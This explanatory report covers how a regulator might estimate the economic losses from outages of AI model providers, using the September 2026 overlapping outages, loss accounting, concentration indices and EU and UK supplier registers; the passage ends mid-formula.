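# Estimating the economic losses from a major AI model outage

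## What an AI outage is and which losses to count

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build many different products. Only a few companies, called providers, run such models and sell access to them. An AI outage is a period in which a provider's models stop answering, or answer too slowly or unreliably to use. Work then stops at the same time in firms that may be otherwise unrelated. The economic loss is the value of what those firms, and the firms that trade with them, fail to produce. A regulator estimating this loss has to decide which kind of failure to estimate and whose losses to count. Two careful estimates of the same outage can differ more than tenfold because of these choices alone.

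### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages. Outages of single services are common, as Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for three to fail at once.

| Service | Began (Pacific time) | Ended | Length | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
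| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | about 3 hours | an infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | about 10:07 a.m. | 3 hours 37 minutes | an outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. | 34 minutes | a routing error |

The last row is the least certain. The 34 minutes come from OpenAI's account of the routing error, which Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports along with a second, later period of errors. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that OpenAI resolved the issue only at 9:55, which makes the same incident 132 minutes long. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' own incident records and found that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. Using OpenAI's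 shorter figure reduces that overlap to 34 minutes. The disruption may have lasted past 9:55 for some users, because OpenAI warned that people who control its coding tool Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.

Of the three failures, the case for a shared cause is strongest for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic is an obvious candidate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a Memphis data centre, drawing 340 megawatts for its computers, whose chips SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of its capacity. But Anthropic also runs on other companies' infrastructure, and it did not say where its fault lay. If Anthropic does occupy the whole of Colossus 1, a fault confined to that building should not have affected Grok. The lease also covers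 capacity at a second site, Colossus II, so a fault there, or in something the two sites share, would better explain why both services failed. SpaceXAI has not said where the fault was.

No public evidence links OpenAI's outage to Memphis. OpenAI attributed it to the routing error, though some users suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found no reported downtime at the three big cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, said its services were running normally. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in Google's cloud service history and concluded that nobody had demonstrated a shared upstream failure.

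Whether the two outages had a common cause is still unknown, and the answer matters a good deal for a loss estimate. If both providers failed because they rely on the same hosting company, they will probably fail together again. If the timing was chance, a firm with accounts at both is much safer than it seemed that morning.

### How a request reaches the model

Suppose a customer types a question into the help window of an online shop. The shop's help software, the application, adds its own instructions and sends both to a provider through an API, the channel by which one program calls another. The provider's front systems check the account and pass the request to a group of machines that hold a copy of the model, in a data centre the provider may own or rent. The machines generate an answer, which travels back the same way. Some firms buy access to a model through a cloud company, which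 adds another layer. A cloud failure, such as the AWS outage of October 2025, can then cut them off from a model that is still running.

Any of these layers can fail alone. In one incident, OpenAI traced blank ChatGPT replies to its content delivery network, the servers that send web pages to browsers. Misconfigured security rules had blocked some files, so up to 20% of page loads showed no answer even though the model had written one. In another, people could not log in because OpenAI sent out a configuration update that did not match an internal service already in use. Willison, in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, describes how a new monitoring tool overwhelmed the software that manages OpenAI's machines in December 2024 and took nearly everything offline for four hours. The fault can also lie partly outside the company. BTW Media reported an incident in which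 OpenAI was working on a fix with an unnamed infrastructure provider.

Who loses from an outage depends on which layer fails. A broken web page stops people who chat in a browser but doesn't affect software that calls the API. A data centre failure may stop only the models that run there, which could explain why Anthropic's notice on 3 September listed only three of its models. Claude's failure affected both its website and its API. Reports of OpenAI's problems that morning mention ChatGPT and Codex but not the API, so companies whose own software called OpenAI's models may not have been affected.

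Firms also differ in how they depend on the provider. A firm has a direct dependence if it has its own contract or account, and a hidden dependence if it relies on the provider through a supplier's product, often without knowing it. On 3 September, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a status notice from Duke University's computing office, warned staff and students about ChatGPT, Codex and "other applications and services that rely on OpenAI models", but did not list the others.

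### Four events that need separate estimates

**A short outage** lasts minutes or hours and ends before most firms change how they work. All three failures on 3 September were short outages. Much of the loss depends on whether people can do the interrupted work later that day.

Losses from **degraded service** are harder to estimate, because the model still works for some requests. On the night of 2 June 2026, OpenAI's API responded slowly for a little over two hours, while Codex wrongly rejected requests and some ChatGPT users could not log in (OpenAI, 2026). The share of requests that fail is a poor guide to the share of work that stops. A person who gets a blank page loses a few seconds refreshing it. If failures are independent, an automated agent that must make 50 calls in a row, each with a 5% chance of failing, finishes about 8% of its jobs without retries and about 88% with a single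 retry per call. Providers often don't disclose the error rate. In the incident that BTW Media followed, OpenAI had disclosed neither the rate nor the number of customers affected.

**A multi-day failure** of a whole provider would differ in kind from the outage on 3 September. All three services were back within four hours that day, so any estimate for several days based on that morning is an extrapolation. In a longer failure, queues of postponed work would grow too long to clear, and firms would start moving to other models in earnest. One possible cause is the end of Anthropic's data centre lease. According to the SpaceX stock market filing quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic pays 1.25 billion dollars a month for the capacity, and either side can end the deal at 90 days' notice. Willison also quotes Elon Musk reserving the right to take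 the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and calls this a new supply chain risk.

**Permanent withdrawal** removes one model while its provider keeps operating. The nearest case was temporary. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records their return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Those 19 days are not a good test of a long outage, because Anthropic's other models kept running and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have built much on it.

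When a model becomes permanently unavailable, the loss is mainly the cost of switching to another and any lasting drop in quality. Switching can be slow even for a customer with a strong motive. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US Department of War fell out with Anthropic in March 2026 and said in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows elsewhere, which left up to a third still to move after three months.

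### One shop, four loss figures

Direct loss falls on firms whose own work or products stop because the model is unavailable. Indirect loss falls on those firms' suppliers and customers. Either loss can be calculated using several accounting measures, and a hypothetical example shows how much the results differ.

A hypothetical online shop for bicycle parts receives many of its orders through an AI assistant. On an ordinary day it sells parts for $20,000. It pays $12,000 for those parts, $2,000 for packing and couriers, and $1,000 for software and other services that cost the same however much it sells. Wages take $3,500 and the owner keeps $1,500. One day, the model behind the assistant fails for the whole 12-hour trading day. Half the customers use the ordinary order form instead, and the rest leave without buying. The shop's impairment share, the fraction of its normal output lost while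 the model is unavailable, is therefore 50%.

*Revenue* is what customers pay, and the shop takes $10,000 less than usual.

*Gross output* is the total value of sales, including sales of goods and services used up in making other products. For a factory or a software company, it is close to revenue. For a shop, statistics offices count only the markup on goods resold unchanged. The shop in this example normally earns $8,000 in markup a day and loses half of it, $4,000, in the outage.

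*Value added is* gross output minus purchased inputs, and its sum over all firms is gross domestic product. The shop's value added is normally $5,000. During the outage it saves $1,000 on packing and couriers, and its value added falls by $3,000. That is a 60% fall, more than the 50% impairment share, because the shop's software bill does not fall with sales. Wages do not fall either, so the owner makes a $1,500 loss for the day.

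*Insured loss* is the part that insurance policies pay. Suppose the shop's policy covers lost value added, but only after the first eight hours. The last four hours of the day account for a third of the loss, so the insurer pays $1,000. The same policy would have paid nothing for any of the three outages of 3 September.

Recapture is the output that businesses postpone during an outage and make up afterwards. If 60% of the missing orders arrive the next day at no extra cost, every loss estimate falls by 60%.

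| Measure | Ordinary day | Lost during the outage | Still lost after recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Gross output | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| Value added | $5,000 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Insured loss | none | $1,000 | $400 |

So one shop's bad day cost $10,000 or $400, and both numbers are correct.

Adding up lost revenue across firms creates another error, because it counts the same goods more than once. If the shop cancels $6,000 of orders from a parts maker and gives its courier $1,000 less work, those two firms suffer indirect losses. The three firms' lost revenue adds up to $17,000, although customers spent only $10,000 less. The value added lost by the shop and all its direct and indirect suppliers cannot exceed that $10,000, so value added is the right measure of a loss to the whole economy. Totals of gross output also double count, but gross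 output is still useful for tracing who buys from whom.

### Common-cause failure and cascade

A common-cause failure occurs when many firms fail at once because they share a supplier, whereas a cascade spreads from one firm or system to another. If a problem in Memphis took down both Claude and Grok, that was a common-cause failure, and if their users then overloaded ChatGPT, that part was a cascade.

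Sharing a supplier can make firms fail together without raising the average number of failures. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing their AI tools on a given day, and the failures are independent, about ten firms are down on a typical day and almost never more than 25. If all 1,000 use one provider, they all go down together on one day in 100, on average, and none are down on the other days. The average is ten firms a day in both cases. A regulator who looks only at averages will miss the difference, and so will a firm that judges its backup by how rarely each provider fails.

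Failover means switching to another model or provider when the usual one is unavailable. It helps only to the extent that the second provider's outages are independent of the first's. On 3 September, Claude was impaired for 173 minutes. By OpenAI's figure, ChatGPT was also impaired for 34 of those minutes, so an office that switched to it would have had an unimpaired alternative for the other 139, or 80% of the outage. If the overlap was 93 minutes, that share falls to 46%.

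To estimate a common-cause loss, the analyst lists everyone who depends on the provider, assigns each a loss, and adds up the losses. The order in which firms fail doesn't matter. To estimate the loss from a cascade, the analyst needs a map of the links between firms and a rule for when trouble at one firm stops the next. Adding a single link can sharply increase the total. Once the analyst knows that a shop depends on the provider through its software supplier, the shop can go on the list, even though this hidden dependence resembles a cascade.

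Talk of "systemic risk" tends to blur cascades with failures that hit many firms directly. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the term to finance, where one widely used definition describes a cascade, in which an event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". But two of the paper's four levels of AI risk are the failure of a single widely adopted model and the synchronised failure of several, and both can do great damage without a chain. The paper also criticises the EU's AI Act for presuming systemic risk mainly from the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Training compute doesn't measure how many firms would stop without the model, and a smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure could matter more.

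### The chain of estimation

An estimate has to answer five questions in order: who depends on the model, how much of their work stops, for how long, how much they make up later, and what spreads to others. For one industry the first four give the direct loss:

Direct loss = V × d × s × h × (1 − r)

Here V is the industry's value added per hour, d the share of it produced by firms that depend on the provider, s the average impairment share in those firms after any failover, h the length of the outage in working hours, and r the fraction recaptured. For example, an industry might add $10 million an hour, with 30% of that coming from firms that depend on the provider. If those firms lose 20% of their output for three hours and later make up half of the lost output, the direct loss is $900,000. The fifth question adds the indirect loss. If that were 40% of the direct loss, the total would be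 $1.26 million.

The formula is a simplification even for the bicycle shop. It gives $2,500 before recapture, while the accounts give $3,000 because the shop still had software bills during the outage. The formula's terms also depend on each other. A longer outage leaves less room to catch up, so r falls as h rises, and s may also fall as people find ways to work without the tool.

The larger difficulty is that the terms are multiplied together, so their errors compound. Suppose the analyst knows the hourly value added and the length of the outage exactly, but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction about the dependent share, the impairment share and the fraction never made up. If all three are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the loss estimated at $900,000 could be as little as $112,500 or as much as $7.2 million.

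## Measuring direct dependence on AI providers

The first unknown in the loss formula is d, the share of an industry's value added that depends on the provider. A regulator can look for evidence of it in business surveys, supervisors' questionnaires, registers of contracts, and the providers' billing and usage records. These sources all exist for other purposes, and none measures d directly.

### Business surveys

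The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and publishes results every two weeks. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

That quarter is a share of firms, while d is a share of output, so it can't be used directly as d in the formula. In an industry of 100 firms, for example, ten large ones might produce 80% of the value added and 90 small ones the rest. The 25 firms that use AI would then produce 83% of the industry's value added if they included all ten large ones, but less than 6% if they were all small.

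The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, noted in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that the Census survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly and that the large number of small firms can hide heavy use at big ones. The survey's two AI questions at the time asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and whether it planned to within six months. Neither identified the provider or the task, so a bank that used a model to screen payments would give the same answer as a café owner who used one to write menus.

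Other public data measure dependence less directly. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI patent applications in ten years, but patents don't show what AI the banks buy. For an outage estimate, surveys are most useful for tracking growth and identifying industries to study more closely.

### Supervisors' questionnaires

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked UK financial firms in 2022 and 2024 how they used AI and who supplied it. The Financial Stability Board considers these surveys among the richest public sources on the subject. Third parties implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18%.

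That 44% is a share of mentions, so a provider that a bank named because of a small trial counts as much as one whose model checks every payment. In the same survey, firms rated only 16% of third-party implementations and 12% of foundation model uses as highly material. These self-reported ratings date from 2024, before much of the growth in AI agents.

Data from this source is often old. The Board asked authorities how they monitored AI, and fewer than half of the 28 respondents collected data every year. None collected it more often. The top-three share in the UK rose by an average of 13 percentage points a year between the two surveys, so a figure can be badly out of date before the next one appears.

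The answers are also hard to compare, because some firms report a model they bought and modified as a third party's, while others report it as their own. Most of the surveys and reporting schemes are voluntary, so the firms that reply may not be typical. The Board's respondents suggested cutting questionnaires to a few high-value questions, and one authority attributed its very high response rate to simple questions.

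### The EU register of information

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services. Firms file the register with their national supervisors, who pass it to the three EU authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets.

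The European Commission set the fields in Implementing Regulation 2024/2956. The main ones cover:

- the provider's legal identifier, country and parent company;
- the contract's yearly cost, dates, notice period, type of service and data location;
- the business function that the service supports, whether that function is critical or important, how many hours the firm can wait to get it back, and whether the effect of losing it would be low, medium or high;
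- for services behind critical or important functions, how hard the provider would be to replace, whether the firm has an exit plan and whether it has identified an alternative.

The register is much closer to what a loss estimate needs than an adoption rate is. An analyst can count the firms that depend on one provider for a critical function, then weight them by size. But a rating of "high" doesn't give the percentage of output lost, and the register doesn't distinguish an hour's loss from a week's. Its list of service types, as adopted in 2024, has no entry for AI models, so a model contract will probably be listed under cloud software, and the analyst will have to search by provider name. Many subcontractors are missing. The register also covers only finance, and nobody files anything like it for retailers, law firms or software companies.

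The three authorities used the registers to decide which suppliers they should oversee directly. In ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's securities markets authority describes the steps. The authorities collected the registers, assessed each provider's criticality with national supervisors, notified the candidates and considered their replies. Article 31 of the Act, which HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* gives as the basis of the method, has four criteria:

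- the damage to financial services if the provider suffered a large-scale failure;
- the importance of the financial firms that rely on it;
- how far those firms' critical or important functions depend on it, directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

On 18 November 2025, EU regulators published a list of 19 critical providers. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It also included data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

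The same day, Cloudflare, which was not on the list, suffered a global outage lasting several hours because of a faulty configuration change. A-Team Insight notes reports of downtime at several online brokers and trading platforms. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that other unlisted companies could also meet the four criteria. So a provider's absence from the list is weak evidence that its failure would be harmless.

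No company that specialises in AI models is on the list either. The authorities are supposed to update it every year, but on 3 December 2026 Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) still gave the 19 providers designated in November 2025 as the current list, which does not include Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris the day before, officials indicated that AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but set no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains that a provider can apply for designation itself.

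EU financial firms also report serious ICT incidents. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, Risk.net, 2026) covers the first annual report on these incidents, which attributes a third of failures to third parties. Incident reports show only the dependencies that have already failed, but they offer an easy way to check the register, because a bank's filing is incomplete if it omits a supplier the bank blames for an incident.

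### The UK's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime with a looser test. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the FCA, but as the FCA explains, it can also act without one. The procedure takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

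The first four UK critical third party designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the local companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI model company.

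In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector considers critical. The Committee welcomed the first four designations in July but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use grows, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The government expects the total to stay small. Even if it adds an AI company, the list will identify only a few suppliers and will not measure how much anyone depends on them.

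Designation helps with loss estimates because it gives regulators access to a supplier's information. UK regulators can gather information from a designated supplier about its services to the financial sector, and EU regulators can request information, investigate and inspect. Until regulators designate an AI model company, they have to ask its customers for information or rely on the company to volunteer it.

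### Providers' billing and usage records

AI providers hold the most precise data on direct dependence. Their billing systems record each paying customer's name and spending, and their usage logs record which model answered each request and when. No survey can match these records for coverage or speed, and the regulator doesn't have to rely on what firms remember.

Data on when people use a model is especially valuable because an outage affects different parts of the working day in different places. Claude's outage on 3 September 2026 lasted from 9:23 a.m. to 12:16 p.m. in New York and from 2:23 to 5:16 p.m. in London. New York offices lost most of a morning and London offices the end of an afternoon, while many people in California had barely started work when it ended. A regulator with hourly usage by country and industry could set h, the number of working hours lost, separately for each.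 With logs from two providers, it could also see how many customers switched from one to the other, and test the suggestion that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT.

The logs do not record the purpose of the work. A firm that spends $500 a month on payment checks that cannot wait ten minutes may be more dependent than one that spends $50,000 a month on summaries of old documents that can wait until next week. Ranking by billing would make the second firm look a hundred times as dependent as the first. The provider also may not know who the end users are when an account belongs to a software company with thousands of customers or to a cloud company that resells the model. Personal accounts that staff use for work are even harder to assign to an employer.

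Customers' names and volumes are commercially sensitive, so a regulator may have to work with totals. Requests per hour by industry and country would be enough for most of the calculation, provided that the regulator also gets separate figures for the largest accounts.

### What the Financial Stability Board would measure

The Board calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a financial institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The same service can be critical at one bank but not at another. The Board proposes indicators for criticality, concentration and substitutability, each of which relates to a different part of the loss formula.

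| Property | Examples of the Board's indicators | Use in a loss estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | registers of critical AI services; the number of critical applications from third parties; services listed in banks' recovery plans | shows where the impairment share, s, is likely to be high |
| Concentration | the number of critical services that rest on one provider or on closely connected ones; market shares in models, hardware, infrastructure and data | shows how much use can fail at once |
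| Substitutability | relative cost and performance of widely used services; cost and time of switching; the number of competing providers | shows how far failover would reduce s, and how soon |

To judge how much a failure would matter to the whole financial system, the Board would also count the systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on third-party AI, and measure the share of the sector's assets they own. Weighting by assets corrects the worst flaw of counting firms, which is that it treats large and small ones alike. But assets don't measure output, and none of the Board's indicators shows how much output an outage would stop.

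The Board acknowledges that little of this information is collected. Only a few authorities assess criticality, mostly by asking institutions to assess themselves, and the Board says surveys alone may not be enough. It found little evidence that authorities examine substitutability in depth. Many AI providers are outside financial supervisors' remit, and the surveys generally leave them out.

Substitutability is probably the weakest of the three. Public leaderboards, which the Board suggests for comparing cost and performance, can show that a rival model is just as good, but not whether a firm's software works with that model or whether the firm's security team has approved it.

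### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. It runs from near zero, when there are very many small providers, to 10,000, when one has everything. Suppose that provider A has 40% of AI use, B has 30%, C has 20% and D has 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Now suppose that B and D rent the same data centre while A and C each have their own. At the data centre layer the shares are 40, 40 and 20:

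40² + 40² + 20² = 1,600 + 1,600 + 400 = 3,600

Combining two shares raises the index by twice their product, here 2 × 30 × 10 = 600. If A and B had shared a host instead, the index would have risen by 2,400, to 5,400. A regulator therefore gains most from checking where the largest providers are hosted.

If each provider independently has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, then 1% of use is down on average, whatever the providers' market shares. The spread around that average depends on the index. The standard deviation is 5.4 percentage points at an index of 3,000 and would be almost 10 if one provider had the whole market. The same arithmetic applies to data centres, where an index of 3,600 gives a standard deviation of 6.0 points. The largest single failure takes out 40% of use at either layer, but either of two data centres could cause a loss of that size, compared with only one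 provider.

An analyst should calculate the index at each layer where a failure can start and keep the scores separate, because a lower score at one layer does not mean less risk at another. If A splits its work equally between two data centres of its own, the data centre shares become 20, 20, 40 and 20, and the data centre index falls to 2,800. This reduces exposure to fires and power cuts, but not to a faulty update that A sends to both data centres.

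The published data do not allow this yet. Even at the provider layer, the UK finding that three providers received 44% of mentions is consistent with an index anywhere from about 650 to about 1,940. The index would be about 650 if the three had equal shares and the rest were tiny. It would be about 1,940 if one provider had nearly all of the 44%.

Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, propose an index for the industry's own inputs. They score computing, energy, capital, talent and data for vulnerability from 0 to 1, partly with square roots of Herfindahl-Hirschman scores, and combine them as follows:

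Index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^α₁ × (1 − V₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^α₅

Each V is the vulnerability of one input and each α is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The inputs multiply because a developer needs all of them at once. If any V reaches 1, the index is 1, however plentiful the other inputs are. The three economists' weights, which include 0.40 for computing and 0.30 for energy, give an index of 0.82, while equal weights give 0.55. Recalculating from their published input scores gives 0.81 and 0.59, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the weights clearly matter a great deal.

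The energy score is fragile too. AI's energy use grows by 15% a year and world energy production by 4%, and any ratio above one receives the maximum score of 1. Only a low-confidence estimate of gains in chip efficiency lowers the score to 0.90. When Pirrone and colleagues drop their less certain estimates, the energy score rises to 1, and so does the whole index. They read this as strengthening their case, but it looks more like a sign that the index cannot distinguish a serious constraint from a total stop.

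A simpler objection to using the index for outages is that it measures the industry's ability to keep producing models. A shortage of researchers or investors could delay next year's model without interrupting requests to this year's. The economists leave the effects on users to later research. A regulator should not use 0.82 as a probability of failure or as a share of output at risk.

### Why market share does not measure criticality

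A provider's market share shows how much people use it, while its criticality depends on what stops when it is unavailable. To illustrate the difference, suppose that each firm dependent on the four hypothetical providers uses only one of them and has no backup.

| Provider | Share of use | Value added of dependent firms, per hour | Impairment share | Loss per hour | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
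| A | 40% | $8 million | 5% | $400,000 | 11% |
| B | 30% | $6 million | 10% | $600,000 | 17% |
| C | 20% | $3 million | 5% | $150,000 | 4% |
| D | 10% | $4 million | 60% | $2,400,000 | 68% |

Provider A's customers mostly draft documents and can carry on by hand, while provider D's customers have built the model into their order systems. An hour without D costs six times as much as an hour without A, although D has a quarter of A's usage. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated on losses, is about 5,000 at the provider layer. It is about 7,290 at the data centre layer because the building that B and D share accounts for 85% of the potential loss.

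A regulator who had only market shares would have started with A. The UK survey suggests that this mistake would be easy to make, because firms rated few of their foundation model uses as highly material, so a count of uses consists mainly of work that can be delayed.

### A minimum set of fields

The existing registers could support a much better estimate with a few additions. For each important use of AI, the regulator needs seven fields.

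| Field | Who can supply it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model and purchase route (own account or cloud reseller) | firm | assigns the use to the right provider |
| Function supported and its value added per hour | firm | gives V × d |
| Usual hours of use | provider | gives h for an outage at a given time |
| Share of the function's output lost after an hour, a day and a week | firm | gives s before failover |
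| Backup provider, date of the last live test, and share of the work it carried | firm | gives s after failover |
| Share of postponed work that the firm can make up | firm | gives r |
| Data centres and cloud regions that serve the account | provider | shows which uses can fail together |

The record for the bicycle shop in the earlier example would list $417 of value added per hour, half of it lost without the assistant, no second model, and 60% of the missed orders made up the next day. An eighth field, for costs that continue during an outage, would capture the software bill that the formula leaves out.

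A regulator should send this form to the largest firms and only a sample of the small ones. In the industry where ten firms produce 80% of the value added, it could question those ten closely and take a small random sample of the other 90. Firms will have to guess some answers, especially the share of output they would lose after a week, because few have experienced an outage that long. A supervised outage exercise can test the guesses for shorter periods.

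Providers have to fill in the data-centre field, because a customer usually can't tell which data centre handles its requests. The data centre can also change while the customer's contract stays the same. For example, a register filed in April 2026, a month before Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, would have shown no link between Claude and the company behind Grok.

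## Finding dependence hidden inside other companies' software

A firm can report on a regulator's form only the AI it knows it uses. The owner of a bicycle shop may know which company sells the shop its help assistant, but not whose AI model writes the answers. The shop's bills list only its software suppliers, so the analyst has to find out which AI models those suppliers depend on.

### How the provider drops out of sight

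The simplest case is a software company that calls a model from inside its own product. Asana and ClickUp, which sell project-planning tools, have listed OpenAI among the companies that handle their customers' data, according to Nightfall AI's *2026 AI Agent Risk Report*. The note-taking tool Notion has listed both OpenAI and Anthropic. A design studio that uses Asana pays Asana, and OpenAI does not appear in the studio's accounts.

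A cloud platform can also resell a model as part of its own service, as Microsoft does with Anthropic's models in its office software. Until January 2026, a company that wanted those models in Microsoft's products had to opt in and accept Anthropic's commercial terms. On 7 January, Microsoft began supplying them under its own contract and switched them on by default for most business customers outside the UK, the EU and EFTA countries such as Norway. A company that had already opted in still used the same models for the same work, but this dependence on Anthropic was now hidden behind its contract with Microsoft. A survey of contracts would therefore have recorded a fall in Anthropic's customers.

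A firm's use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant doesn't establish its exposure to an outage of Anthropic's models either. In the EU, EFTA and UK, those models were at first off by default. For Copilot inside office programs such as PowerPoint, Microsoft now turns them on by default for organisations there whose accounts date from after 25 March 2026, while the default for older accounts varies. Two firms in Paris can therefore use the same product but have different exposures because one opened its account a month later. Copilot displays a notice when Claude is in use, but the person who fills in the regulator's form may never see it.

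Some chains of dependence run through several large companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites public documents that describe ByteDance using OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and IBM renting them when a client's application needed a larger model.

A product that uses a routing service isn't tied to one model. GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, has an "Auto" setting that picks a model for the programmer. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, the choice depends on each model's current health and the difficulty of the task. The programmer can find out which model answered only afterwards, by hovering over the reply.

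OpenRouter, an independent router, runs no models itself. When several companies host the same model, it spreads calls among them by default, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) explains. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) notes that a router that picks the model can pass calls to another that picks the host. A contract with the first router then shows neither which model is used nor which company hosts it.

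Routing also makes past use a weaker guide to future loss. If Anthropic handled 60% of a product's requests last week and fails today, the router may send them all to OpenAI, so most of the work can continue. But *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes how existing routers treat each request separately, so if the failed provider held the history of a conversation, the replacement model receives only the latest message. If the router itself fails, the product can't reach any of the models behind it.

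### How many firms a direct count misses

Suppose a firm buys software from 20 companies, and each has a 5% chance of relying on provider A, independently of the others. The chance that none of them relies on A is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The firm therefore has about a 64% chance of relying on A through at least one of them.

If a quarter of all firms also have their own account with A, whatever software they buy, the share with some link to A is 25% plus 64% of the remaining 75%, or 73%. A survey that covers only accounts would find the 25% and miss about two-thirds of the linked firms. These figures depend heavily on the assumed 5% per supplier. At 2%, the chance of a hidden link is 33%, and at 10% it is 88%.

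These percentages measure contact, and a firm can have contact with a provider without losing much when it fails. If each of the 20 products supports a twentieth of the firm's output, and a product that relies on A loses a tenth of its usefulness without the model, the calculation is:

20 suppliers × 5% chance × 5% of output × 10% lost = 0.5% of output

So the firm has a 64% chance of a link to A and an expected output loss of 0.5% while A is down. Two-thirds of the economy could "depend on" one provider in this sense and still lose little output during an outage. The loss could be large, though, if the affected product is the one firms use to take orders.

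Suppliers' choices are unlikely to be independent, because companies that sell similar software face similar prices and often build on the same cloud. Suppose one firm in five buys from software companies of which 25% rely on A, and the rest buy from companies that don't rely on A. On average, 5% of a firm's suppliers still rely on A, but only 20% of firms have any link to A, and each of those has about five affected suppliers instead of one or two.

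Correlation has cut the number of exposed firms by more than two-thirds without changing the average number of affected products per firm. Total losses would also be the same if they simply added up, but they probably don't, because a firm can work around the loss of one tool more easily than the loss of its order system, help desk and accounting software all at once. An analyst who knows only the 5% average can't tell these two economies apart.

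### When the backup has the same provider

Hidden links also create false redundancy, in which a firm pays for a backup that fails along with the original. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) gave an early example. A company stores its application's data with two separate providers for safety, but both get their network connections from the same supplier. The providers' contracts with that supplier are confidential, so the company can't see the problem until both stores become unavailable.

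A shared provider can make two suppliers much more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose two help-desk suppliers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time. If half of each one's downtime comes from a provider they share, both are down at once just over 0.25% of the time, about a hundred times as often.

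Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta. The nuclear safety study *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) uses methods of this family, which split a component's total failure probability into an independent part and a part that comes from shared causes. With U for each supplier's downtime:

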